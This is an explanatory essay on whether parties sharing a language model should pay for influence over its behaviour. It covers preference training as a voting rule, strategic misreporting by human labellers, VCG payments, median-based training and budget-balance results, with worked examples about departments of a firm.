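# Paying for Influence over Shared AI Models: Is It Legitimate, and Can It Work?

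## Why money enters the question of how a shared AI model should behave

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer can shape its behaviour, including how blunt it is, what it declines to help with, and whether it brings up faith when someone mentions a bereavement. Many people and organisations often use the same model, so each choice affects all of them. They disagree about what the choices should be, so someone has to decide whose wishes count and how much.

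One proposal is that the parties who share a model pay according to how far their wishes change its behavior. A well-designed price gives each of them a reason to report those wishes honestly. The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people still produce a good collective result. The field is commonly nicknamed "inverse game theory" (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*) because the designer starts from the desired result and picks a game that leads to it. Its application to language models is recent. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) dates the main strands from 2023.

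### How preferences get into a model

A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text, then adjusts its behaviour using human judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard form of this method in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The developer shows people, called annotators, a prompt with two candidate answers, and they pick the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score. The wider the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely a randomly chosen annotator is to prefer the higher-scoring one. In the most common version, a one-point gap corresponds to a probability of about 73%.

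Next, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying from the model it started as. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's spread of answers has moved from the old one, and β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores half a point higher. With β at 1, training turns the even split into about 62 to 38. With β at 10, the favoured answer appears more than 99% of the time. Small differences in the scores can therefore decide nearly everything about what users see, which makes it matter a good deal whose comparisons went into them.

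People differ in which model answers they prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, recruited by the polling firm YouGov. Each participant chose among four answers to everyday prompts, and two of the answers reflected opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reason. Preferences varied widely within every country. When a user writes about struggling with a loss, for example, some people want the model to offer the support of faith, and others want it to say that healing takes time. The 21 language models in the study clustered around secular, self-expressive values when they answered in English, and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Newer models have since replaced those 21, so the 41% figure is dated, but the finding that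 people's preferences vary widely is more durable.

Each party could have its own model, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, argue that separate training is often too expensive and can raise privacy problems. Their examples are departments of one company, or hospitals in one city, that share core values but differ in focus. Halpern and colleagues describe cheaper methods that fit a small add-on for each user, along with the worry that these reinforce what people already think. Personalisation can settle a disagreement about tone, but it does little where the parties need the same behaviour from the model, as when a firm must give all its clients consistent advice, or where an answer to one user can harm somebody else.

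### Why averaging invites exaggeration

If annotators disagree for lasting reasons, developers who pool everyone's comparisons into one reward model are combining conflicting preferences into a collective choice, though they may think of it as measurement and of the disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. This eighteenth-century voting rule here scores each answer by how often people prefer it to a random alternative. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Many developers first reduce the comparisons to majority verdicts. That step changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins.

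The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome even when the votes stay the same. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, elects A. A method that drops the narrowest majority whenever majority preferences form a cycle elects B.

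Pooling has a second weakness, which is why money enters the question: people can gain by exaggerating what they want. Suppose a firm's legal and sales departments share an assistant, and the firm sets the assistant's caution, on a scale from 0 to 10, at the average of the two departments' reports. Legal wants 8 and sales wants 4, so honest reports give 6. Legal does better by reporting 10, which raises the average to 7. Sales can respond by reporting 0, which brings it down to 5. The same thing would happen whenever one department wanted more than 5 and the other wanted less, however much more or less they wanted.

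Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for preference training in which the provider maximises the sum of the groups' valuations, less a penalty for drift, and charges nothing. Under mild conditions, a group that sees some value in every possible answer but prefers some to others always gains by understating its value for the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report. The researchers also tested two simple lies on a small model, Llama-2 7B, with one group that cared about harmlessness and another that cared about humour. A group got a model more to its taste by overstating either its size or how much its preferences differed from the other group's. The model is old, but the incentive comes from the rule for combining reports, so a more capable model would not remove it.

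*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a single labeller who answers strategically can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. This result is about incentives and is not evidence that annotators lie today. A hired worker with no stake in the model has little reason to lie, but a company, church or campaign group that will be affected by the model has more.

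A developer could also discourage lying without payments, by taking the median report instead of the average. If three departments want caution at 4, 6 and 8, the median is 6, and the department that wants 8 gains nothing by reporting 10. Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea. It is approximately proof against lying, and it approaches the best result for the group as the number of labellers and the amount of data grow, provided that the developer can set each relevant feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. They also prove that without such an assumption, any method that uses no payments and is fully proof against lying can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the attainable benefit, where k is the number of labellers.

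Even where a median works, it ignores how much anyone cares about the outcome. A department that mildly prefers 4 counts as much as one that would face lawsuits if the value were below 8. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) identifies a related problem when some annotators are more accurate than others. The median cannot give the best annotator extra weight, so its average error never shrinks to zero. The paper also examines an alternative that shifts weight between annotators according to their past reports, but this lets an annotator with a strong private preference gain weight by exaggerating.

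A price could let a party express how much it cares while making exaggeration expensive. This is why payments are attractive, but it doesn't mean that nothing else works. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them often impractical.

### The terms of the argument

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the parties' reports into an outcome and, if money is involved, payments. For example, "set caution at the average and charge nobody" is a mechanism, though a poor one. Sun and colleagues divide their mechanism into a training rule that determines the model and a payment rule that determines the charges. A *transfer* is any payment a party makes or receives under the mechanism.

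*Social welfare* here means the sum of what the outcome is worth to each party. Suppose a strict assistant is worth $900 to the legal department and $100 to sales, while a relaxed one is worth $300 to legal and $600 to sales. The strict assistant yields more social welfare ($1,000 versus $900), but it leaves sales $500 worse off than the relaxed one would. If legal then transfers $550 to sales, both departments do better than they would have with the relaxed assistant.

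That sum relies on *quasi-linear utility*, the assumption that a party's well-being equals the value it places on the outcome minus the money it pays. Legal ends up with 900 − 550 = 350. The formula treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, at every level of wealth. That simplification is harmless for two departments of one firm, but it is false for a billionaire and a cleaner, because the most each would pay depends on their means as well as on how much they care.

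In a *truthful mechanism*, each party does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. A textbook example is a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody can gain by bidding more or less than the object is worth to them. For shared models, the leading candidate is the VCG payment, which charges each party for the loss its participation causes the others.

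### What counts as paying, and when

People who write about AI training use the word "pay" for different things, most familiarly an annotator's wage. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the usual channels for recruiting annotators. The developer pays these workers for their labour, and the wage gives them no claim on how the model turns out. Feedback doesn't require a wage, either. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from ordinary, anonymous users and judging the quality of their feedback by whether they prefer the stronger of two models. Wages for labels raise questions about labour and representation, but they have no bearing on whether influence should have a price.

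*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction in which advertisers buy influence over a shared text directly. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a bid, and the bids set how much weight each model gets. If two advertisers bid $3 and $1, the higher bidder's model gets three quarters of the weight. In the paper's example, the advertisers are a fictitious resort and a fictitious airline, and at intermediate weights the output is a single advertisement for flying to Hawaii with the airline and staying at the resort. The paper contrasts this auction with rules that combine proposals without money and weight every participant equally.

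A party can also pay a charge based on the effect of its report. In Sun and colleagues' scheme, each party states what it values and pays according to how much its report affects everyone else, so a report that changes nothing incurs no charge. Bids and charges can overlap in practice, because Dütting and colleagues also derive a second-price rule, under which the bid fixes the weight and the auction computes the payment. Both arrangements let a party with more money move the model further, so both are open to the same moral complaint.

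People can pay to influence a shared model either during training or when it generates text. In Sun and colleagues' scheme, they pay once, during training, and the result carries into every later conversation, so the payment buys some lasting influence over the model's values. In Dütting and colleagues' scheme, they pay when the model produces a particular piece of text. Each payment is small, and its effect is easy to reverse because the underlying models don't change and different bidders can shape the next answer.

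Advertising is the natural use for serving-time payments, and *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) applies VCG payments to advertisements inside chatbot answers. Oddly, the person who reads the answer, and whom it is meant to sway, does not bid. In theory, the paper's framework could extend to trading off a model's helpfulness against its harmlessness. Money is optional when the model is serving answers as well. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) combines several people's views into one text without bids or payments.

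### Two questions, and a range of cases

Whether such payments are workable is a question of economics and engineering. To show that they are, someone has to produce a rule and state the assumptions under which honesty is each party's best strategy. The money collected must go somewhere without distorting the incentives, and the parties must be able to afford the computing. Tests should then show that actual models and people behave roughly as the assumptions require. A proof that no rule can combine these properties would show that the payments are unworkable. For practical purposes, so would experiments in which people kept misreporting under a rule that makes honesty their best strategy.

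Whether the payments are legitimate is a moral and political question, and a mechanism that gives every party reason to report its wishes truthfully could still be illegitimate. A defender of payments has to justify them to a party that cared just as much but had less to spend, and show why they are better than equal votes or quadratic voting with voice credits, where everyone gets the same budget of points and each extra vote on an issue takes more points than the last. An opponent has to explain what is wrong with a payment that leaves every party better off by its own account. Prices also determine only how much each party's wishes count, so no payment rule can settle who the parties should be. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) treats the choice of whose preferences serve as the reference as a separate question from how the model should behave.

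The answers may well differ between a firm, a group of hospitals and a public assistant. Departments of a single firm have a common owner, a transfer between them is an entry in the accounts, and a manager can overrule the result. Hospitals that share a model have separate budgets, and their patients, who have the most at stake, take no part in the decision. According to Press.pl's *OpenAI*, about 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT, a public assistant, every week. They differ enormously in wealth, most of them could never place a meaningful bid, and the assistant also affects people who have never used it. Sun and colleagues' theorems cover groups that resemble the departments and hospitals, and applying them to a public assistant requires further argument.

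## How a payment can make honest reporting the best strategy

Suppose three departments of a firm share an assistant, and the firm has to choose its style. A cautious style is worth $60 to department 1. A frank style is worth $50 to department 2 and $30 to department 3. Each department places no value on the other style. The firm asks the departments for these figures and picks the style with the higher total. If everyone is honest, frank wins by $80 to $60.

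When reports are free, department 1 does better by claiming $100. The firm then picks cautious, which gives department 1 its $60 and costs the other two $80.

The VCG payment takes away that gain. To find a department's charge, the firm works out which style would have won without that department and how much better off the other two departments would have been with that style.

| Department | Winner without it | Others' value without it | Others' value with it | Payment |
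|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cautious, $60) | Frank | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| 2 (frank, $50) | Cautious | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| 3 (frank, $30) | Cautious | $60 | $50 | $10 |

The firm collects $40, which it can't simply hand back without disturbing the incentives.

If department 1 claims $100 again, cautious wins, and department 1 pays the $80 that the other two lose for an outcome worth $60 to it. It ends up $20 down, whereas honesty would have left it at zero. Any claim above $80 has the same result, and any claim below $80 leaves the outcome unchanged. Department 2 can't profit from a lie either. It pays $30 whether it reports $50 or $500, because its report affects its charge only by changing the outcome. If it reports less than $30 to save money, cautious wins and it misses out on a net gain of $20.

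If departments paid what they reported, departments 2 and 3 would both lower their figures towards the lowest total that still wins. If they misjudged that total and reported $30 and $20, cautious would win even though frank is worth more to the firm. Singh and de Raaij (2026) make this comparison for auctions in *The VCG Mechanism*, a set of Harvard lecture notes. A bidder who pays their own bid wants to bid just above the runner-up, and the second-price auction removes that temptation. Its price is the VCG payment for a single item, since the winner's presence costs the runner-up exactly what the item was worth to them.

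### Why no lie can do better

Write vᵢ(x) for what outcome x is really worth to party i, and R₋ᵢ(x) for the total value that everyone except i reports for x. The firm adds i's own report to R₋ᵢ(x) and picks the outcome with the highest total. Call that outcome c. It then charges party i

pᵢ = maxₓ R₋ᵢ(x) − R₋ᵢ(c)

The first term is the most that the others could have had without i, and the second is what they get with i present. Under quasi-linear utility, party i's net payoff is vᵢ(c) − pᵢ, which rearranges to

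[vᵢ(c) + R₋ᵢ(c)] − maxₓ R₋ᵢ(x)

Party i's report does not appear in the last term, so i can affect only the bracket, by changing c. The bracket is total welfare, with i counted at its true value and everyone else at their reported values. If i reports honestly, the firm picks the outcome that maximises the bracket. If i lies, the firm maximises something else, which can leave the bracket the same or smaller but never larger. This holds whether or not the others report honestly.

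For department 2, the bracket is $80 under frank and $60 under cautious, and the term it can't affect is $60. Its payoff is therefore $20 if frank wins and nothing if cautious wins, so it wants the firm to pick the style with the higher total. Equivalently, the other departments' reports set the prices each department faces. Department 1 can have frank for nothing or cautious for $80, and department 2 can have cautious for nothing or frank for $30. An honest report gets each department the better deal at those prices.

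The payment also makes a subtler lie unprofitable, as an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows. One labeller cares only about one feature of the answers, say warmth, and another only about a second, say brevity. Answer A scores ½ on both, while answer B scores ¾ on warmth and 0 on brevity. If both labellers report honestly, A wins with a total value of 1 against ¾. If the first labeller pretends to dislike brevity as much as it likes warmth, B wins, and the first labeller's benefit rises from ½ to ¾. Under a VCG payment it would owe ½, the second labeller's loss, and keep only ¼, less than the ½ it gets by reporting honestly. The proof doesn't limit the number of outcomes, so they can be all the models that a training run might produce. Each party's report can be a reward model, as in Sun and colleagues' scheme. This takes extra computing, because the developer has to find the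 best outcome again with each party left out.

The proof works for any last term that i's report cannot change, so a designer could choose a different one. Without a last term, each party would receive the value that the others report, and the firm would pay its three departments $160. Under the VCG version, every charge is zero or more. Singh and de Raaij also prove that under this version no party is worse off for taking part.

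Staying away is an odd point of comparison, though, because the others would still decide. If the assistant is already cautious and department 1's true stake is $100, the department would pay $80 for the assistant to stay as it is. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, point out that people may find it unacceptable to pay when a proposed project doesn't go ahead, and that it takes time or experience to persuade them that honesty is the best policy under this rule. According to Singh and de Raaij, bidders also found it hard to predict what they would pay in the VCG auctions that Facebook, Twitter and Google have all used at some point to place advertisements.

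The firm can give some departments more weight than others, as long as it fixes the weights in advance and adjusts the charges to match. It has much less freedom to replace the sum with another goal, such as making the worst-off department as well off as possible. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) cites Roberts' theorem, a classical result that, with some qualifications, a weighted sum is the only goal a truthful rule can maximise exactly when parties may value the outcomes in any way, even if the rule uses money.

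The guarantee covers only one party acting alone, so it doesn't stop parties from conspiring. If departments 2 and 3 agree to report $61 each, frank would still win if either one's report were removed, so neither owes anything and together they save $40. The guarantee also covers only a single decision. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* notes that payment schemes for language models have mostly dealt with one-off reports, whereas people on a platform that gathers feedback continuously can misreport now to gain influence later. Finally, the proof assumes quasi-linear utility, which fails when some parties are much richer than others.

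### What truthful rules can achieve without money

The three departments could also vote. Frank would win two to one, and nobody would pay. Majority rule between two options is truthful, because nobody can gain by voting against their own preference, but as Osborne and Rubinstein note, it ignores how much each person cares. If department 1's stake rose from $60 to $100, frank would still win, even though cautious would be worth $20 more in total than frank.

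With three or more options, even truthfulness becomes hard to get. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, applies to any voting rule that leaves nothing to chance and under which at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator who always gets their favourite, or somebody can gain by misreporting in some situations.

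The theorem assumes that a voter might rank the possible outcomes in any order. It doesn't apply when there are payments, because each outcome then includes a charge, and preferences about charges are predictable. Everybody would rather have the frank style for $10 than for $30. The VCG rule relies on that regularity in preferences, and a rule without money would have to rely on a different one.

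Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to prove that, in the worst case, training without payments achieves 1/k of the attainable benefit with k labellers. Their proof treats training as an election. Each candidate answer is a separate feature, so labellers can rank the answers in any order, and a truthful training method becomes a truthful voting rule. Each labeller values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and the rest at close to 0.

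A method that always follows one of the k labellers does badly when the others share a favourite answer that is that labeller's close second choice. The shared favourite is worth nearly k in total, but the method picks the one labeller's favourite, which is worth about 1. It therefore achieves only about 20% of the best possible total with five labellers, and 1% with a hundred. If the method only chooses between two fixed answers, both may be worthless to everyone.

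A developer could also choose by lottery. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their proof to lotteries by treating every truthful lottery as a mixture of rules that always pick one voter's favourite and rules limited to a fixed pair of options. This is too narrow, because a coin toss between one voter's two favourite options is also truthful, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out. In the case that Kleine Buening and colleagues use against lotteries, everyone has a different favourite and the same second choice, and the coin toss would select that second choice half the time.

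*Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) gives a short argument that the 1/k figure still holds. Suppose there are k outcomes and k parties, and each party wants only its own outcome, which it values at 1. Some outcome must have a probability of at most 1/k. Now suppose the party that wants that outcome values it at a million instead. A truthful rule cannot raise the outcome's probability when the party reports a million, because the party would then have reported a million even when it valued the outcome at only 1. The rule therefore delivers roughly 1/k of the attainable welfare. A developer can match that figure by choosing an outcome at random without asking anyone.

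A better argument for payments than the voting theorem is that, without a price or some means of checking, a truthful rule cannot distinguish a huge stake from a claim to have one. The resulting loss depends on how much stakes can differ. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen study voters whose scores all run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, so nobody can have a million times more at stake than anybody else. With two options, majority vote achieves the highest possible total score. With three options and many voters, a rule that uses the scores of one randomly chosen voter guarantees more than 66% of the best total, but no truthful rule can guarantee 94%. The guarantees get worse as the number of options grows, and economists still have no full description of the truthful lotteries that use scores as well as rankings.

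### Assumptions that soften the bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own remedy is a median method. They assume that how much a labeller likes an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can set each feature separately, anywhere within a fixed range. The method estimates each labeller's weights from their comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for error in these estimates, it then looks for the model that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

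Leaving that allowance aside, the model becomes as frank as the range allows if the median weight on frankness is positive, and as cautious as it allows if the median is negative. Claiming to feel more strongly can't change that sign, and honesty would be exactly optimal if the developer could see the weights directly. But the developer has to estimate them, and an error can flip the sign of a median, so someone may gain slightly by lying. The bound on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

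Adding labellers brings the method close to the best result for the group only if the median weight settles close to the average weight. This happens when preferences are spread evenly around the centre, but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 30% of labellers want a feature with a weight of 10, and the other 70% mildly dislike it with a weight of −1. The average is 2.3 but the median is −1, so the method pushes the feature the wrong way, however many labellers are recruited. Payments are attractive in this same case, where a minority is strongly affected.

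Kleine Buening and colleagues don't expand on their remark that payments are often impractical, and their theorems have no bearing on it.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe a different set of rules without payments. They also assume that preferences are weighted sums of features, and they show that any truthful rule without payments amounts to offering each person a menu determined only by the others' reports, like the departments' price list but without prices. One such rule holds a separate vote on each prompt between two possible answers. Since a person's benefits add up across prompts, they do best by voting honestly on every one.

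Another is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and answers as that person would like. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model whose answers vary at random can give each person the same expected benefit as the random draw, either exactly or as closely as the developer wants.

Ordinary preference training is closely related to these rules. Under certain assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons serves people as well as one that answered each prompt by consulting a randomly chosen labeller. If labellers always choose the answer they like better, they have no way to exaggerate their preferences, so honest reporting is their best strategy. If their choices are noisy, as the standard statistical model assumes, a labeller gains by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them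 to, and more consistency always helps. This is a subtler form of lying than reporting $100 for a $60 preference, and how much of it happens is an empirical question.

In the worst case, random dictatorship is as bad as a rule can be. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, for any fixed set of odds, some pattern of preferences leaves it with as small a fraction of the best total as one likes. This happens when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. They then measured the loss on real choices in four settings, giving every participant the same chance of being drawn:

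| Choices about | Share of the best total lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which language-model answer is better | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice, averaged over all choices. A margin of 1 would mean that everyone agreed on every choice. The loss grows as people divide more evenly. The language-model data cover 2,387 annotators, so a ceiling of 1/k, where k is the number of annotators, would be about 0.04%. Random dictatorship delivered 74% of the best total, measured from a baseline where a coin toss settles every choice.

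### How far a worst-case bound supports charging people

The two figures are compatible because the 1/k bound concerns what a free rule can guarantee for every possible group, while the 74% is what one free rule achieved for an actual group. A firm deciding whether to charge its departments needs a figure like the 74%, measured for its own departments. The bound is still a useful warning that a good average result comes with no guarantee.

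The comparison between the VCG rule and the free rules is also uneven. The VCG rule gets a perfect score by assuming that everyone values money in the same simple way. The free rules get 1/k without any comparable assumption, and they do much better with one. If the options vary along independent features, or the stakes can't differ much in size, most of the gap may close. Whether the assumption about money is more realistic than the ones about features depends on who the parties are.

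The scoring also excludes the payments. In the three-department example, the VCG rule and a simple majority vote both pick frank, which is worth $80. The departments keep the whole $80 after a vote, but under VCG they keep $40 and the firm collects the rest. This makes no difference to an owner who gets the money either way. Three independent hospitals in the same position would be better off voting, unless they got the money back in some other form.

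Complete truthfulness is also a demanding standard. An and Du list other defences against strategic annotators, including voting rules that are harder to manipulate and feedback forms that collect more than a bare preference. None of these makes lying pointless in every situation, but a developer may reasonably accept a rule that a well-informed party could occasionally exploit if the alternative is charging everyone. The argument about the party with a stake of a million also depends on nobody being able to check that party's claim, but a firm's legal department, for example, can show its managers the lawsuits it is worried about.

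The case for a price is strongest where a few parties have very unequal stakes that outsiders can't verify. The measured losses are weak evidence about such groups because Wojtowicz and colleagues infer the strength of a preference from how consistently a person chooses. A hospital that stands to lose $10 million may choose no more consistently than one that stands to lose $100,000.

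## What happens to the money collected: the budget-balance results

Under the VCG rule, the three departments pay $40 for a decision that is worth $80 to them. Parties without a common owner would want that money back, and the obvious method is to return $13.33 to each. But a party that expects a share of the money has a reason to increase the total. Department 1, which loses the decision anyway, could report $79 for the cautious style instead of $60. The frank style still wins, by $80 to $79, but department 2 now owes $49 and department 3 owes $29. The total rises to $78, and department 1's share rises to $26.

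A mechanism has *budget balance* if the transfers among the parties sum to zero. Splitting the collected money equally among the parties balances the budget but undermines the honesty that the charges were meant to secure. A better-designed refund can return some of the money while preserving honesty, but economists proved in the 1970s that in general no refund can return all of it and do so.

### Why truthful rules leave money over

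Write hᵢ for the part of the VCG charge that party i's report can't affect. With R₋ᵢ(c) again standing for the others' reported value for the chosen outcome, the charge is

pᵢ = hᵢ(the others' reports) − R₋ᵢ(c)

Economists call every rule of this form a Groves mechanism, and VCG is the version with one particular hᵢ. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that no other payments make a welfare-maximising rule truthful. Their proof assumed quasi-linear utility and let parties value the outcomes in almost any way. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the result still holds when the designer can rule out many valuations in advance, as long as the remaining ones are "smoothly connected". This means any of them can change gradually into any other without passing through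 an excluded valuation. For instance, if a stake could be $20 or $60, it could also be anything in between.

A party loses almost nothing by telling a small lie. Slightly raising its report seldom changes the winner, and when it does, the party was nearly indifferent between the two outcomes after counting the charges. If hᵢ fell even a little as party i raised its report, the party would therefore exaggerate to get the discount. So hᵢ cannot depend on i's report at all.

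Now suppose the payments sum to zero. With n parties, adding up the charges gives

h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ = (n − 1) × W

where W is the highest total value that the reports allow. Each term on the left ignores one party, so W would have to break up into pieces that each leave somebody out. With two departments, that means one piece depending only on department 1 and another depending only on department 2. A rise in department 1's stake would then have to raise W by the same amount whatever department 2 reported.

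It doesn't. Suppose department 1 wants caution, and its stake rises from $20 to $60. If department 2's stake in frankness is $50, the best total rises by $10, from $50 to $60. If department 2's stake is $30, the best total rises by $30, from $30 to $60. No choice of h₁ and h₂ can match both increases.

Green and Laffont (1979) gave the general result that, under quasi-linear utility, no mechanism is truthful, welfare-maximising and balanced for every set of reports when parties may value the outcomes in any way. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, found that in a broad class of settings, truthful rules fail "virtually everywhere" to reach the full optimum, which includes wasting no money.

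A well-known exception applies to the caution scale from 0 to 10. Suppose three departments want caution at 8, 6 and 4, and each loses $3 times the square of its distance from the chosen level. The average, 6, minimizes their total losses. The firm charges each department the losses that the other two suffer, then credits it with $2 times the square of the gap between those two departments' ideal levels. The departments at 8 and 4 pay $4 each, and the department at 6 receives $8. These transfers sum to zero whatever the three report, and each department still does best by reporting honestly. If the department at 8 claims to want 10, its loss plus its net payment rises from $16 to $20.

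The trick works because squared losses make W a sum of terms that each involve at most two departments, so every term leaves a third one out. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, derived the exact condition for budget balance when preferences vary smoothly. They showed that the condition fails for two parties whenever each can always shift the outcome slightly, and conjectured that the quadratic case is the only interesting one that satisfies it. A developer has no particular reason to expect parties' losses to be quadratic.

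### Returning part of the money

A refund is harmless to honesty if it depends only on what the other parties report. One such refund, which the economist Martin Bailey proposed in 1997, gives each of n parties 1/n of what the rule would have collected in its absence. For the three departments it works out as follows:

| Department | VCG payment | Receipts if it were absent | Rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
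| 1 (cautious, $60) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 (frank, $50) | $30 | $30 | $10 |
| 3 (frank, $30) | $10 | $50 | $16.67 |

Without department 1, the other two agree and nobody pays. Without department 2, cautious beats frank by $60 to $30, and department 1 would pay $30. Without department 3, department 1 would pay $50. The firm returns $26.67 of the $40 it collected, and each department still does best by reporting honestly.

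But the firm has promised the rebates before it knows whether it will collect enough to pay them. Suppose department 2 instead values the cautious style at $100. The cautious style now wins by $160 to $30, no single department changes the result, and the firm collects nothing. Without department 1, department 2 would have paid $30 to overrule department 3, and without department 2, department 1 would have paid the same. The firm therefore owes each of these two departments $10 and runs a $20 deficit.

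In *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, Cavallo worked out the largest rebate that avoids this danger while treating parties in the same position alike. For each of the n parties, the firm holds the others' reports fixed and finds the smallest surplus that any report from that party could produce. It then pays the party 1/n of that minimum. Each minimum is no larger than the actual surplus, so the rebates together can't exceed the money available.

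If departments may report anything, the safe rebate is zero for all three. Department 1 could have reported $50 for frank, making the decision unanimous. Department 2 could have reported $60 for cautious. Cautious would then win even with any one department removed, so nobody would pay. Department 3 could have done the same. Cavallo proves that this always happens when reports are unrestricted, because any party could back the others' preferred outcome strongly enough that no single party's report changes the result. *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems* (2008) similarly finds that when a group is deciding whether to build something at shared cost, no truthful rule that avoids a deficit improves on VCG.

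The calculation changes if the firm already knows which style each department favours and only the size of the stake is private. Department 2 can then no longer pretend to want caution, and the firm collects at least $30 whatever department 2 reports. By the same reasoning, it collects at least $10 whatever department 3 reports. The safe rebates are $10 for department 2 and $3.33 for department 3, so a third of the $40 goes back. Department 1 gets nothing, because it could have claimed to have no stake.

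The largest refunds come when parties compete for something that only one of them can have. In Cavallo's example, four parties value an item at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The winner pays 8, and the rule returns 6.5 of it, or 81%. As more parties join, the unreturned part shrinks towards zero. Hervé Moulin, and separately Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer, later designed refund rules with the best possible worst-case guarantees in restricted settings like this one. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) identifies auctions of several objects where a truthful rule can balance the budget completely. An advertising slot in a chatbot's answer resembles the item in Cavallo's example, but a model's general behaviour doesn't, because every party has a view on every option and the designer seldom knows in advance who will side with whom.

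### Balancing the budget by giving up something else

A group can keep all the money if it ignores one member. It names that member before anyone reports, runs VCG among the rest, and gives the ignored member the money collected. Nobody can profit by lying, since the recipient has no influence on the decision. If the group ignores department 1, frank wins and nobody pays. If it ignores department 2, cautious wins and department 1 pays department 2 $30. If it ignores department 3, cautious wins and department 3 receives $50. The last two cases each cost the group $20, because frank was the better choice. Picking the ignored department at random leaves the three with a combined $66.67 on average, compared with $40 if they follow VCG and lose the money collected.

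Nath and Sandholm (2016) proved in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* that, without lotteries, every truthful and balanced rule that treats the options alike has to ignore somebody in this way, even when everyone knows a limit on how large the stakes can be. (Two options are a special case, since a majority vote balances without any payments.) The worst-case loss per party falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of parties, so ignoring one party matters less in a large group than among three hospitals, where it means ignoring a third of them. In two applications with real data, a simple randomized version lost 5 to 100 times less than the worst case.

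Another approach weakens the promise of honesty. The expected-externality mechanism, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, published in 1979, credits each party with the average value that the others can expect, given its report. The other parties fund the credit in equal shares. If gᵢ is party i's credit, its net receipt is

tᵢ = gᵢ − (sum of the others' credits) / (n − 1)

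Every credit appears once as income and once, split among the other parties, as expense, so the transfers sum to zero.

Suppose everybody knows that the legal department's stake in caution is equally likely to be $20 or $60, and that sales' stake in frankness is equally likely to be $30 or $50. If legal reports $60, cautious wins and sales gets nothing, so legal's credit is zero. If legal reports $20, frank wins and sales gets $40 on average, so legal's credit is $40. Sales' credit is $30 whatever it reports, because legal gets its $60 half the time. Legal therefore pays sales $30 if it reports $60, and receives $10 if it reports $20. If its true stake is $60, legal ends up with $30 by being honest and $10 by lying. If its true stake is $20, it gains $10 by being honest and loses $10 by lying.

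Honesty is now each party's best choice only on average, and only if that party expects the others to be honest too. The rule also has to use the correct odds for everyone's stakes. In its simplest form, it requires that knowing its own stake not change what a party believes about the others' stakes, a condition d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call very restrictive. Two hospitals facing the same wave of lawsuits would violate it. They also showed that a looser condition is enough when each party has finitely many possible reports, but the designer still has to know what the parties believe about one another.

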